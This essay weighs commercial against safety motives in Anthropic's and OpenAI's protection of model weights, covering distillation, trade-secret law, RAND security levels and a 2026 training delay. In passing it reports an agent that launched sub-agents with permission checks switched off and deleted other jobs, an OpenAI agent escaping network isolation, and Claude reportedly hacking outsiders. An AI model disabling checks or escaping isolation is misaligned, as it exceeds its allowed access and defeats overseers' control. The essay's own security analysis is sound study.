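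In a close reading of the filing for the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had toned down its usual message to look like a normal business, playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, someone who read only the prospectus would underestimate whatever safety motive Anthropic has. Clinton's interview, read alone, might have the opposite effect.

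Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This disclosure went against Anthropic's interest in selling shares, which makes it better evidence than Clinton's ranking of motives. It is still limited evidence, because Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose the possibility and did not put a figure on it.

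### Is distillation a commercial threat?

In the month of the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said distillation was "not a major threat to us commercially". Yet Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models "may narrow", and distillation is one way that could happen. Anthropic had complained in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that competitors use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently.

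These statements do not conflict. The warning about narrowing differences covers every cause, including rivals' own research and open-weight releases, while Amodei was judging the size of only one, distillation. Anthropic can also believe that distillation saves its competitors a great deal of money without believing that it loses a great deal itself. The statements would conflict if, for example, Anthropic had told investors that it had already lost a large share of its sales to distillation.

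Amodei could still be wrong, and TechCentral.ie's business figures are mixed. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a rival who copies an older model is competing for less than a fifth of it. Data from Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different models, also offer some support. Open models handled 13% of the text there in April 2026 and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers were apparently using cheaper models for low-value work and still paying Anthropic for the rest.

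However, open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, so a good imitation could arrive while the original is still earning the most. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Nobody has shown how much distillation contributed to these drops. Rivals would have made progress without it, and OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its previous level in July.

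If Amodei is right, Anthropic's opposition to distillation is harder to explain by profit, and its stated concern about national security is more believable. Anthropic says that a model distilled without permission lacks the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. But Amodei also had an interest in listeners believing that national security was the reason, and "major" is too vague for sales figures to easily prove him wrong.

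The company's contracts are useful evidence because they weren't written to answer critics. Anthropic's *K12 DPA*, an agreement for schools, bars customers from using the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. The ban depends on whether a product competes with Anthropic, not on whether it is dangerous. It would apply to a competitor that distilled Claude and added excellent safeguards, but might not apply to a customer that trained an unsafe model for a purpose in which Anthropic had no business interest, although other rules could. OpenAI's terms contain a similar ban. Commercial protection is evidently at least part of the reason for opposing distillation. That does not refute Amodei, since a contract clause is easy to add and a company will include one even against a minor threat.

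### Trade secrets and "reasonable measures"

A company can have a legal reason to guard its weights, apart from preventing their use in making bioweapons or protecting its current sales. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A company that left its weights on an unprotected server could therefore lose the right to sue a rival that copied them. Publishing the weights permanently ends their trade secret status.

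Trade secret law does not require perfect protection. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers had flown over a chemical plant under construction and taken pictures that could have revealed a secret process. The appeals court held that DuPont did not have to put an expensive roof over the unfinished plant to keep its rights. Owners usually meet the legal standard with confidentiality agreements, passwords, limited access and some monitoring, which are mostly the kind of measures RAND expects at its lowest security levels. The wish to keep a legal claim can explain those measures, but not specialised hardware or years of work to keep out a foreign intelligence service, which would not obey an American court anyway.

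The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how low the standard can be. Over about a year, Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential material on Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI data centres. He pasted text into a note-taking program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He was involved with technology companies in China at the time. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

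Prosecutors had to show that Google had protected the material, so they pointed to guards, entry badges, restricted access and network monitoring. Ding's lawyers replied that documents open to thousands of employees could not be secrets. The conviction means the jury considered Google's measures reasonable, even though one employee had defeated them with ordinary office software. A company can therefore meet the legal standard and still be an easy target for the insiders that RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop. However, the case concerned chips and software rather than model weights, which are much bulkier.

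The charges also combined commercial and national-security reasons for secrecy. Trade-secret theft is an offence against an owner, while economic espionage involves intent to benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department chose to bring both charges, so the case's emphasis on China is evidence of the government's priorities rather than Google's.

In a civil suit, the company chooses its own argument. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring away employees to obtain trade secrets, including source code and methods for building data centres quickly. To win such a case, a plaintiff must prove that the information was secret and valuable and that the defendant wrongfully acquired or used it. Whether the technology could hurt anyone is irrelevant to that claim, so xAI had no reason to discuss it. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had described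 its former employees' conduct without adequately alleging wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to file an amended complaint.

Trade-secret law is much less useful against distillation because it allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. *License to Distill*, an analysis from the investment firm Variant, explains that copyright law also fits poorly. The distiller never sees the weights and copies only the model's outputs, and the US Copyright Office does not regard machine-written outputs as protected. These limits help explain why Anthropic's agreement for schools forbids both reverse engineering and training competing models. People also dispute whether distillation is wrongful at all. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 open letter, which Anthropic did not sign, that defends it as a legitimate technique.

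### Differences of emphasis and contradictions of fact

Clinton and Anthropic each gave the reason that mattered to their audience when Clinton spoke of non-proliferation and the company later told investors about intellectual property. But Clinton had also acknowledged the intellectual property explanation, and the filing includes the danger to humanity. These two statements would prove pretext only if the company had denied to one audience what it told the other, and it did not.

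Speakers do not always separate commercial reasons from security ones. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in March 2025, Amodei warned that spies, probably from China, were trying to steal algorithmic secrets, and asked the American government for more help. He used the secrets' commercial value to explain both why spies would steal them and why the government should care. Some were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code, he said, according to the Romanian outlet TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*.

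It is hard to show that stated motives contradict each other, because a person can sincerely have several. Facts are easier to compare, such as how many people can read the weights, whether an attacker has ever got in, and how much revenue a copied model has cost. Companies have reasons to shade these facts differently for different audiences. In a trade-secret case it helps to say that few people had access, while a company recruiting researchers may prefer to advertise how freely its staff share their work. Ding's lawyers based part of their defence on a similar gap between the secrecy Google claimed in court and the openness of its internal documents. If an AI company told a court that 50 people could read its weights and told an outside evaluator that 500 could, that would be a reason to distrust its other safety claims, whatever its motive for guarding the weights.

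## How well the weights are protected in practice

Assessors with enough access can measure a company's defences, even though outsiders cannot see its motives. Economic theory suggests that a company guarding only its own property would keep out criminals and rivals but leave gaps that a state could use. Ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic that reached the press in December 2026 allow a rough comparison with that prediction.

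### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both companies at or slightly below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Protothema attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and does not name the assessors. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She also said that this level was itself well below what a company needs against a state like China (Free Press Journal, 2026). Her remark fits the anonymous ratings, because a company can lack some of SL3's many separate controls and still be close to the level.

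A company at SL3 should usually stop criminal gangs and industrial spies, but not leading states. RAND estimates that these states' top-priority operations may cost up to $1 billion each. The strongest models cost more than that to develop, so a state could spend the full $1 billion to steal one and still save money.

The newspaper offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli summary of the article. Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, but that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take further investment as well as cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Almost any company would give OpenAI's reply, whatever the state of its defences.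 Anthropic's is more informative because the company came close to conceding the criticism.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thought the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. Rosen put more weight on how stronger security could slow the companies' research, since they would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. She also wanted the government to share classified assessments of the threat, which no company can produce for itself.

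### What Anthropic concedes about insiders and states

The main weakness in Anthropic's weight security is that it isn't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state-backed attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic had already admitted this in August, two months before it filed to sell shares to the public, in an appendix to its second Risk Report on the dangers its models pose. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the appendix. Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's SL3. ASL-3 aims to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic added that no leading developer currently meets a standard that covers the attackers ASL-3 leaves out.

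Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses the term "sophisticated insiders" for any insider who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore applies to the employees with the easiest access to the weights, however little they know about espionage. RAND expects a company at SL3 to stop disloyal employees, so the exclusion may be one reason for a rating slightly below that level.

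An attacker outside the standard's scope still has to get past the defences. Anthropic lists ten controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its network. The limit works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At one megabyte a second (a made-up figure for illustration), copying the file would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

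Another control requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. In Nevo's example of 50 people with access, the chance of at least one leaker was 64%. If a theft takes two disloyal people, the chance of having at least two in the group is 26%, and they would still have to find each other. The rule is weaker if the thief can trick a colleague into approving the request.

Both risk reports list the same ten controls. In the August version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which six, so outsiders know what kinds of defence exist but not where they fall short.

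Two incidents that rud.is describes illustrate the gaps. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The deletions alerted staff, but an insider quietly copying a file would not have drawn attention in this way. Anthropic says its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee, or all activity on such clusters. In another case, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They could query the models but could not copy the weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the access.

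Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent because it is adding computing sites run by different providers, some more secure than others, and because attackers are gaining from better AI faster than defenders are. It also points out that people have more reason to steal a model's weights when they can no longer distill the model or pass as ordinary customers.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that ASL-3 was no longer good enough. Anthropic had disclosed that it was using an unreleased system, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than anything it sold, and he thought the theft of that model would be extremely bad. But he also credited the company with voluntarily publishing embarrassing facts. These admissions are a reason to give some credence to its other factual statements about its own weaknesses. The claim that no competitor does better deserves less credence,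 because Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' defences and benefits from the comparison.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Public evidence about the other companies consists mostly of their own descriptions. Google DeepMind rated itself at 0 out of 4 two years ago and may have improved since. In 2025, xAI drew the line between criminals and states in roughly the same place as Anthropic. Meta's phrase "commercially practicable" could describe almost any level of protection. These descriptions use different scales and come from different years, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

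DeepSeek and the developer of GLM publish the weights of their leading models, so theft matters to them only before release or for models they decide to keep private.

### What set off the spending

Companies that tighten security when a rival threatens their sales are more likely to have a commercial motive, while those that do so when a model becomes dangerous are more likely to be concerned about external harm. OpenAI and Anthropic seem at first to be clear examples of the two patterns.

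In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet Babel. OpenAI had moved much of its technology onto computers cut off from the internet and other networks, and staff needed a fingerprint scan to enter some rooms. To protect the weights, the company blocked all internet connections unless they were specifically approved. It also restricted sensitive projects to groups of staff called "tents". Employees working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the Strawberry tent before discussing it in shared office space. Inc. Russia adds that OpenAI tightened entry to its data centres and hired security experts with military backgrounds.

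People at OpenAI told the newspaper that this work had sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek was also a clear commercial threat, because its chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's App Store.

Yet most of the new measures would not have prevented distillation, which requires no access to a company's buildings or internal network. OpenAI added separate defences against that. The fingerprint scanners and offline computers make more sense if OpenAI learned from the episode how close behind a Chinese competitor was, and therefore how much it could lose from any leak. That would alarm a company whether it was worried about its sales or about America's lead.

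OpenAI had also begun tightening its security before DeepSeek's release. It introduced the tents in the summer of 2024. That year it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board to oversee cybersecurity, and in October it hired a new security chief, Dane Stuckey, from Palantir, a software company that works for the American government. American officials were warning technology start-ups about foreign spying at the time. A new security chief's plans take months to carry out, so OpenAI might have adopted some of the 2025 measures even without DeepSeek's release, which better explains why the tightening sped up than why it began.

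Anthropic had announced in advance what would trigger stronger security. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework dating from September 2023, ties safeguards to what a model can do. One of the policy's levels, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024, three months before DeepSeek's release, Anthropic set out the security measures it planned for that level, such as temporary rather than permanent access to weights, decoy files to expose intruders, and sweeps of its offices for hidden devices (Anthropic, 2026). By the end of March 2025, it had set up the security team and executive risk council it had planned, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

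Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed this protection, but the company had started work on it early because it expected new models to come closer to the threshold. This timing is what we would expect if concern about external harm motivated the protection.

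However, the models that could do the most damage are usually also worth the most money. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, so it had a growing commercial reason to improve its security that spring, whether or not Opus 4 could help anyone make a weapon.

Models that rank differently on danger and revenue are a better test. In February 2026 Anthropic required only its lower standard, ASL-2, for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, although both were in wide commercial use, and kept some older and less popular models under ASL-3. A company that sorted its models by revenue would probably not have done this, so danger does seem to determine Anthropic's formal standard. But this evidence is weakened because keeping an old model under ASL-3 may have cost Anthropic almost nothing. Many of the ten controls, such as approved laptops and a divided network, protect whole systems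 rather than single files, and Anthropic had already paid for them.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that Anthropic began in April 2026, temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic had concluded that its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, that its staff were running AI agents on a larger scale than its monitoring was designed for, and that it was adding infrastructure faster than it could secure the additions. These reasons concern the likelihood of an attack, which matters as much to a company protecting its property as to one protecting the public.

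During this drive Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. OpenAI reportedly had a similar rule by July 2025. The two rules may differ in scope, and Anthropic already limited outgoing data in other ways. Still, OpenAI, which was spurred by a commercial rival, appears to have adopted this control months before Anthropic, which had a weapons threshold. The rule did not make OpenAI's isolation reliable, as its agent's escape in the Hugging Face incident showed.

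Anthropic's later deadlines fit the safety explanation less well than ASL-3 did. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to broadly harden its defences by 1 July 2027. It hopes to finish early and expects to meet most of its goals before such systems exist, but on these dates the systems could arrive before the defences are ready. Anthropic also doubts that it could move its work onto isolated networks within the next one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

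### What the companies protect, and from whom

A thief could also take a company's product plans, customer data or algorithmic secrets. Stolen product plans hurt almost no one but the company. Stolen customer data hurts the customers first, and then the company's reputation. Weights and algorithmic secrets are the assets that could contribute to a catastrophe.

OpenAI used "tents" to protect its methods before it took the reported measures to protect its weights. The tents greatly reduced the number of people who could see new algorithms under development. For o1, they also concealed an unreleased product, which any commercial company would want to do. Aschenbrenner would have approved for a different reason, because he thought leaked methods were a more urgent threat to America's lead than leaked weights.

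Anthropic has concentrated more on weights, though its 2024 plan also restricted access to training techniques. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late 2026 the company had built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and that it intended to move more of its research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets. Putting weights first makes sense if a company is worried about external harm, because a thief can use them at once, but also if it is just starting with the easier job.

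Anthropic's defences against distillation serve both safety and commercial purposes. The company counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them improves at coding, offensive hacking or biology. Hacking and biology are tests of danger, while coding is also something customers pay for. One defence uses a smaller model to shorten and paraphrase the text Claude produces between the steps of a task, so that an attacker learns less from it. According to rud.is, the defences clearly reduced how much a copy improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust".

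The exclusion of insiders is harder to explain by motive. A company should guard against its own staff whether it cares about profit or the public, since employees who take trade secrets to a competitor are a common commercial threat. The gap more likely exists because the people with access to the weights often need them for work, and every restriction slows them down.

Defences against a company's own leadership would reveal more about its motives. They do little for the business, since top executives already decide what happens to its property, but they could do a great deal to protect the public if an executive tried to copy a powerful model or use it secretly. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect its models from insiders, including the chief executive, and mentions RAND's SL4 in connection with this recommendation.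 Anthropic's own standard still doesn't cover threats from ordinary employees with access. If Anthropic built defences against its own leadership without waiting for its rivals, the decision would be hard to explain by commercial motives.

### Does stopping at criminals reveal a motive?

The reported ratings match what a profit-seeking company would do, and they match Ladish's forecast that existing incentives might lead companies to reach SL3 but not SL5. Stopping states is expensive, and a company may lose little if a state succeeds. A competitor that sold a stolen model would take customers away, but an intelligence service that kept its copy secret might not affect sales. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, raises this possibility in a 2025 essay. The public might never learn of the theft, and the company would then lose neither money nor reputation over the damage to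 national security.

Even so, Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that companies are "rightly" careful about how much time and money they give up for security. He is mostly concerned with time, because secrecy leaves fewer people to work on a project and spot mistakes. He estimated that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company that slowed its research by 50% would soon fall behind, and its researchers might leave for a competitor. Some traditional measures could be self-defeating. If an American AI company required security clearances for everyone, for example, it would lose many of the foreign researchers on whom its lead depends. Companies therefore add security measures gradually, and Brundage expected that this would not be enough to keep out the most capable states.

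A company that cared a great deal about the public could reason the same way. Suppose it is four months ahead of a rival and adopts SL5 alone. A foreign intelligence service that can't break in steals the rival's model instead. The company has delayed the thief by four months and has probably lost its lead to a competitor with weaker security. If it believes it is more careful than that competitor, it may conclude that adopting SL5 alone does more harm than good. This conclusion is convenient for the company, and one with purely commercial motives would make the same argument.

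The ratings are therefore weak evidence about motive. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that, under present conditions, 90% of companies interested only in profit would stop near SL3, as would 75% of those that put safety first. Someone who began with even odds would then be about 55% confident that a company's motive was profit after learning that it had stopped near SL3.

Brundage disagrees with people he calls "security doomers", who think that companies can't protect AI from capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts that companies will probably fail to protect most algorithmic secrets, but he thinks protecting the weights is realistic because the file is huge and almost nobody, even among researchers, needs direct access to it. He imagines a data centre that works like a vault, where only approved kinds of data can pass through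 the cables, several people must agree before the weights leave, and well-funded teams of testers repeatedly try to break in. His main precedent is the private keys that secure much of the internet. A thief could make billions from some of them, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while people around the world rely on them.

He also thinks that companies and governments should share the cost. His priorities are hardware that protects a model's weights even while the model is running, which was not yet practical for the largest models, and free software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it. Even if a company can't afford to stop states from stealing its weights on its own, that doesn't excuse it for neglecting SL3, which RAND thinks a company could reach within a year, or for refusing to help develop shared tools. Anthropic has begun research on letting employees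 use a model without being able to copy it, including a mock-up of a secure research environment, though it postponed the first phase by four and a half months to work on basic hardening.

The main objection to this compromise is that states may be the most dangerous thieves, because they have the computers to run many copies of a model and the specialists to use it. Encryption is a current example. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. American officials say the AI companies' recent discoveries pose no immediate or widespread threat, but a stolen model that could help break encryption would be most valuable to an intelligence service with a large archive of such messages.

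Anthropic introduced ASL-3 because small groups with little expertise might use its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. A state that wants those weapons can generally make them without Claude, so it was reasonable to concentrate on keeping the model away from non-state attackers. That reasoning does not extend to the dangers Anthropic now expects, such as an authoritarian government using automated research to gain a lasting military advantage. As models get closer to being able to do such research, a standard that leaves out state-backed attackers becomes harder to defend on safety grounds.

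The gap also limits how much other safety claims can reassure people. When a company says that its filters stop customers from using a model to build weapons, it means the model running on its own machines, not a stolen copy. Even if the company's tests of its filters are honest and accurate, its conclusion that the overall risk is low still depends on nobody having stolen the weights.

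## What costly actions reveal about motives

Profit-seeking and public-spirited companies might both stop near SL3, so that level of security is poor evidence of motive. A company reveals more when it gives up something a purely commercial company would keep. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted training and held back finished models, and Amodei publicly defended a list of decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. How much these decisions show concern for the public depends on what the company actually gave up in each case and what it got in return.

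### The theory of costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. In his simplest example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it comes more easily to the more productive workers, so y units cost them y/2 and cost the others y.

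Suppose employers pay 2 to everyone who has at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so any worker gains 1 by qualifying. Qualifying costs less productive workers y* and more productive workers y*/2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will qualify, and employers can trust the diploma even though the course taught nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, either both would get it or neither would, and the diploma would be worthless as evidence however expensive it was.

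*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI. It recommends promises and actions that would do the sender political, reputational or financial harm if the sender backed down. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was on the board of OpenAI at the time, so she was praising a competitor.

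The timing of the cost matters too. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science study, separates costs the sender pays at once, costs it pays in instalments, costs it can later recover, and costs it pays only if it breaks its word. A filter that drives away customers every month imposes an instalment cost. Much of the money a company spends on weight security is recoverable, because preventing theft saves the company money.

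The same reasoning as in Spence's example gives a test for AI companies. Let C be the commercial cost of an action and B its commercial benefits, such as good publicity, fewer thefts and friendlier regulators. Let H be the value that a safety-driven company places on the harm to other people that the action prevents. A purely commercial company acts if B is greater than C, and a safety-driven one acts if B + H is greater than C. The action separates them only when:

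B < C < B + H

Basic weight security doesn't distinguish safety-driven companies from commercial ones, because it pays for itself. SL5 may not distinguish them either, because even a safety-driven company might decline to adopt it alone. Strong security is also hard to demonstrate publicly. CSET notes a tension between transparency and security, and a company that published enough detail to prove how much it had sacrificed would help thieves.

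### From motive to trust

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a listener should learn from different actions. Suppose the listener starts with even odds that a company is safety-driven rather than purely commercial. As with statements, the listener multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods in the table. The last column extends the calculation to a safety claim that would hurt the company. It assumes that a safety-driven company would publish an alarming test result 90% of the time and a commercial one 60% of the time, since even a commercial company must worry about leaks and lawsuits.

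| What the company does | Likelihood if safety-driven | Likelihood if commercial | Chance it is safety-driven | Chance it would publish the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing observed yet | – | – | 50% | 75% |
| Basic weight security | 95% | 90% | 51% | 75% |
| Costly delay, little publicity | 30% | 10% | 75% | 83% |
| Costly delay, much publicity | 30% | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| No delay, when one would bring little publicity | 70% | 90% | 44% | 73% |

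Knowing that a company has basic weight security raises the probability that its report is honest by less than half a percentage point, because companies have both commercial and safety reasons to protect their weights. Even excellent weight security is therefore not a good reason to trust a company's test results.

The costly delay is better evidence that a company's safety reports are honest, but by less than one might expect. On these figures, a listener certain that a company was driven by safety would still put the chance of an honest report at only 90%, because well-meaning people can persuade themselves that a damaging disclosure would only help a more reckless competitor. Evidence about a company's candour is therefore more useful for judging its reports than evidence about its motives.

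Publicity makes a delay weaker evidence of a safety motive because it gives a commercially driven company a reason to delay too. A safety-driven company is still just as likely to delay as before, and its delay may prevent just as much harm.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general knowledge. The main aims of the delay were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei said that no particular security incident had prompted the decision and that the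 company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and related work, and Mathur reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2% of the total, but a larger share of the people who can build a frontier model.

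Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. The real loss is probably smaller, because the delay applied to one large training run and smaller research could continue. The researchers may therefore begin in January with better methods than they would have had in November. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that it released new Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its stock-market debut. Any losses from the delay will mostly come in 2027.

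A commercial company might have accepted that cost. One analyst estimated that Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, or about $9 billion every six weeks. As an illustration, if the delay eventually lost the company a tenth of six weeks' sales, or $0.9 billion, better security would make up for it by cutting the probability of a $90 billion loss from theft by one percentage point. Investors valued the company at about $1.4 trillion on the day of the announcement, so the theft of its best model could plausibly cause a loss of that size.

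Anthropic's filing partly supports this reading. On 26 October the company told prospective investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, which fits the dates, and complains that Anthropic presented it to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a delay meant to protect the company's property is weaker evidence of concern for others than one that protects only other people.

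The other measures in the announcement vary in the same way. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and Amodei said that AI tools were finding flaws on this scale across the industry. Fixing such issues and building restricted clusters for the most sensitive models are good practice for any owner of valuable files.

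A smaller commitment is better evidence of motive. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait doesn't prevent theft or improve any product, so its main commercial benefit would be publicity. It also conflicts with the business plan in the filing, which thezvi reads as depending on using AI to build better AI. However, two weeks is short, safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the commitment doesn't provide for anyone to check that Anthropic waits the 14 days.

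Outsiders can't easily check the six-week delay either, because they never saw the original schedule. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits. How long the delay was and what date Anthropic would otherwise have chosen are less certain.

### The stock market's reaction

The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and critics saw the timing as marketing. But the offering had already raised $81 billion, and a company that wanted to use the delay to sell its new shares would have publicised it before the sale. In October the news appeared among the risk factors, where it was more likely to deter buyers. The company and its staff still benefit from a high share price after the offering, so the timing does not rule out a commercial motive.

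The shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, up 15.9%. Early reports of an 8% rise used a price from during trading, $99, which HuffPost Greece took from the Financial Times. If investors had been rewarding the delay, it would have been a very small sacrifice.

There were many other reasons for the rise. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists the delay as bad news for the shares. As good news, it lists a higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue and the company's addition to MSCI stock indexes, which obliges funds that track them to buy the shares. The investment bank Baird also began covering the company that day with a favourable rating. Benzinga's *Anthropic Rallies 12%, Alphabet Jumps 6% as AI Rebound Rolls On* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 6% during trading the same day. Anthropic's shares were recovering from a 26.5%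 fall in the first four days after the offering, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). With swings that large, nobody could detect an effect of two or three per cent in either direction.

Investors had also known about a delay since October, before the shares had a market price, so the 30 November price could reflect only what was new in the essay. In any case, motive depends on what Anthropic expected when it made the decision. If its managers thought the delay would be very costly, a good day on the stock market afterwards doesn't change that.

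### Calvin and Amodei trade lists

Six weeks before the essay, Anthropic's critics had begun asking whether its conduct matched its message. The company had shared a draft AI bill with Congress, and the draft had leaked. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was unhappy with how Anthropic had responded to criticism of the bill. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Calvin wrote on 19 October that Anthropic was still not engaging with the central issue, and that Amodei replied at length two days later.

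Calvin listed nine things. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list and most of the reply. Four were about speed: Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing, spent heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and reported that Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks. Two were about its safety rules, including dropping a promise to pause unilaterally. The last three were a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

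Amodei said the first four were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He defended the rule changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then cited nine of his own decisions from the past year that he said were costly to the company and good for safety.

| Anthropic's decision | What it gave up | What it may have gained | Value as evidence of concern for the public |
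|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict biological safeguards | Customers in biomedical research | Less risk of scandal or lawsuits | Fairly strong |
| Holding back Mythos-class models from February to June | Part of a lead of several months | Publicity, goodwill among cyber-defenders | Fairly strong |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Short-term sales | Less copying by rivals, favour in Washington | Moderate; also fits the national-lead motive |
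| Public clash with the US Department of War | Government business, perhaps much more | Loyalty of staff and some customers | Fairly strong, but not about security |
| Support for limits on chip exports to China | Good relations with industry partners | Slower Chinese competitors | Weak |
| Support for California's SB 53 and other state laws | Political safety | Rules that large companies can best afford | Uncertain |
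| An essay urging government power to block models | Political goodwill | Influence over the rules | Weak |
| Long reports on its models' risks | Staff time, some embarrassment | A reputation for openness | Depends on what they admit |
| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | A very large sum | Reputation | Strong for generosity, weak for caution |

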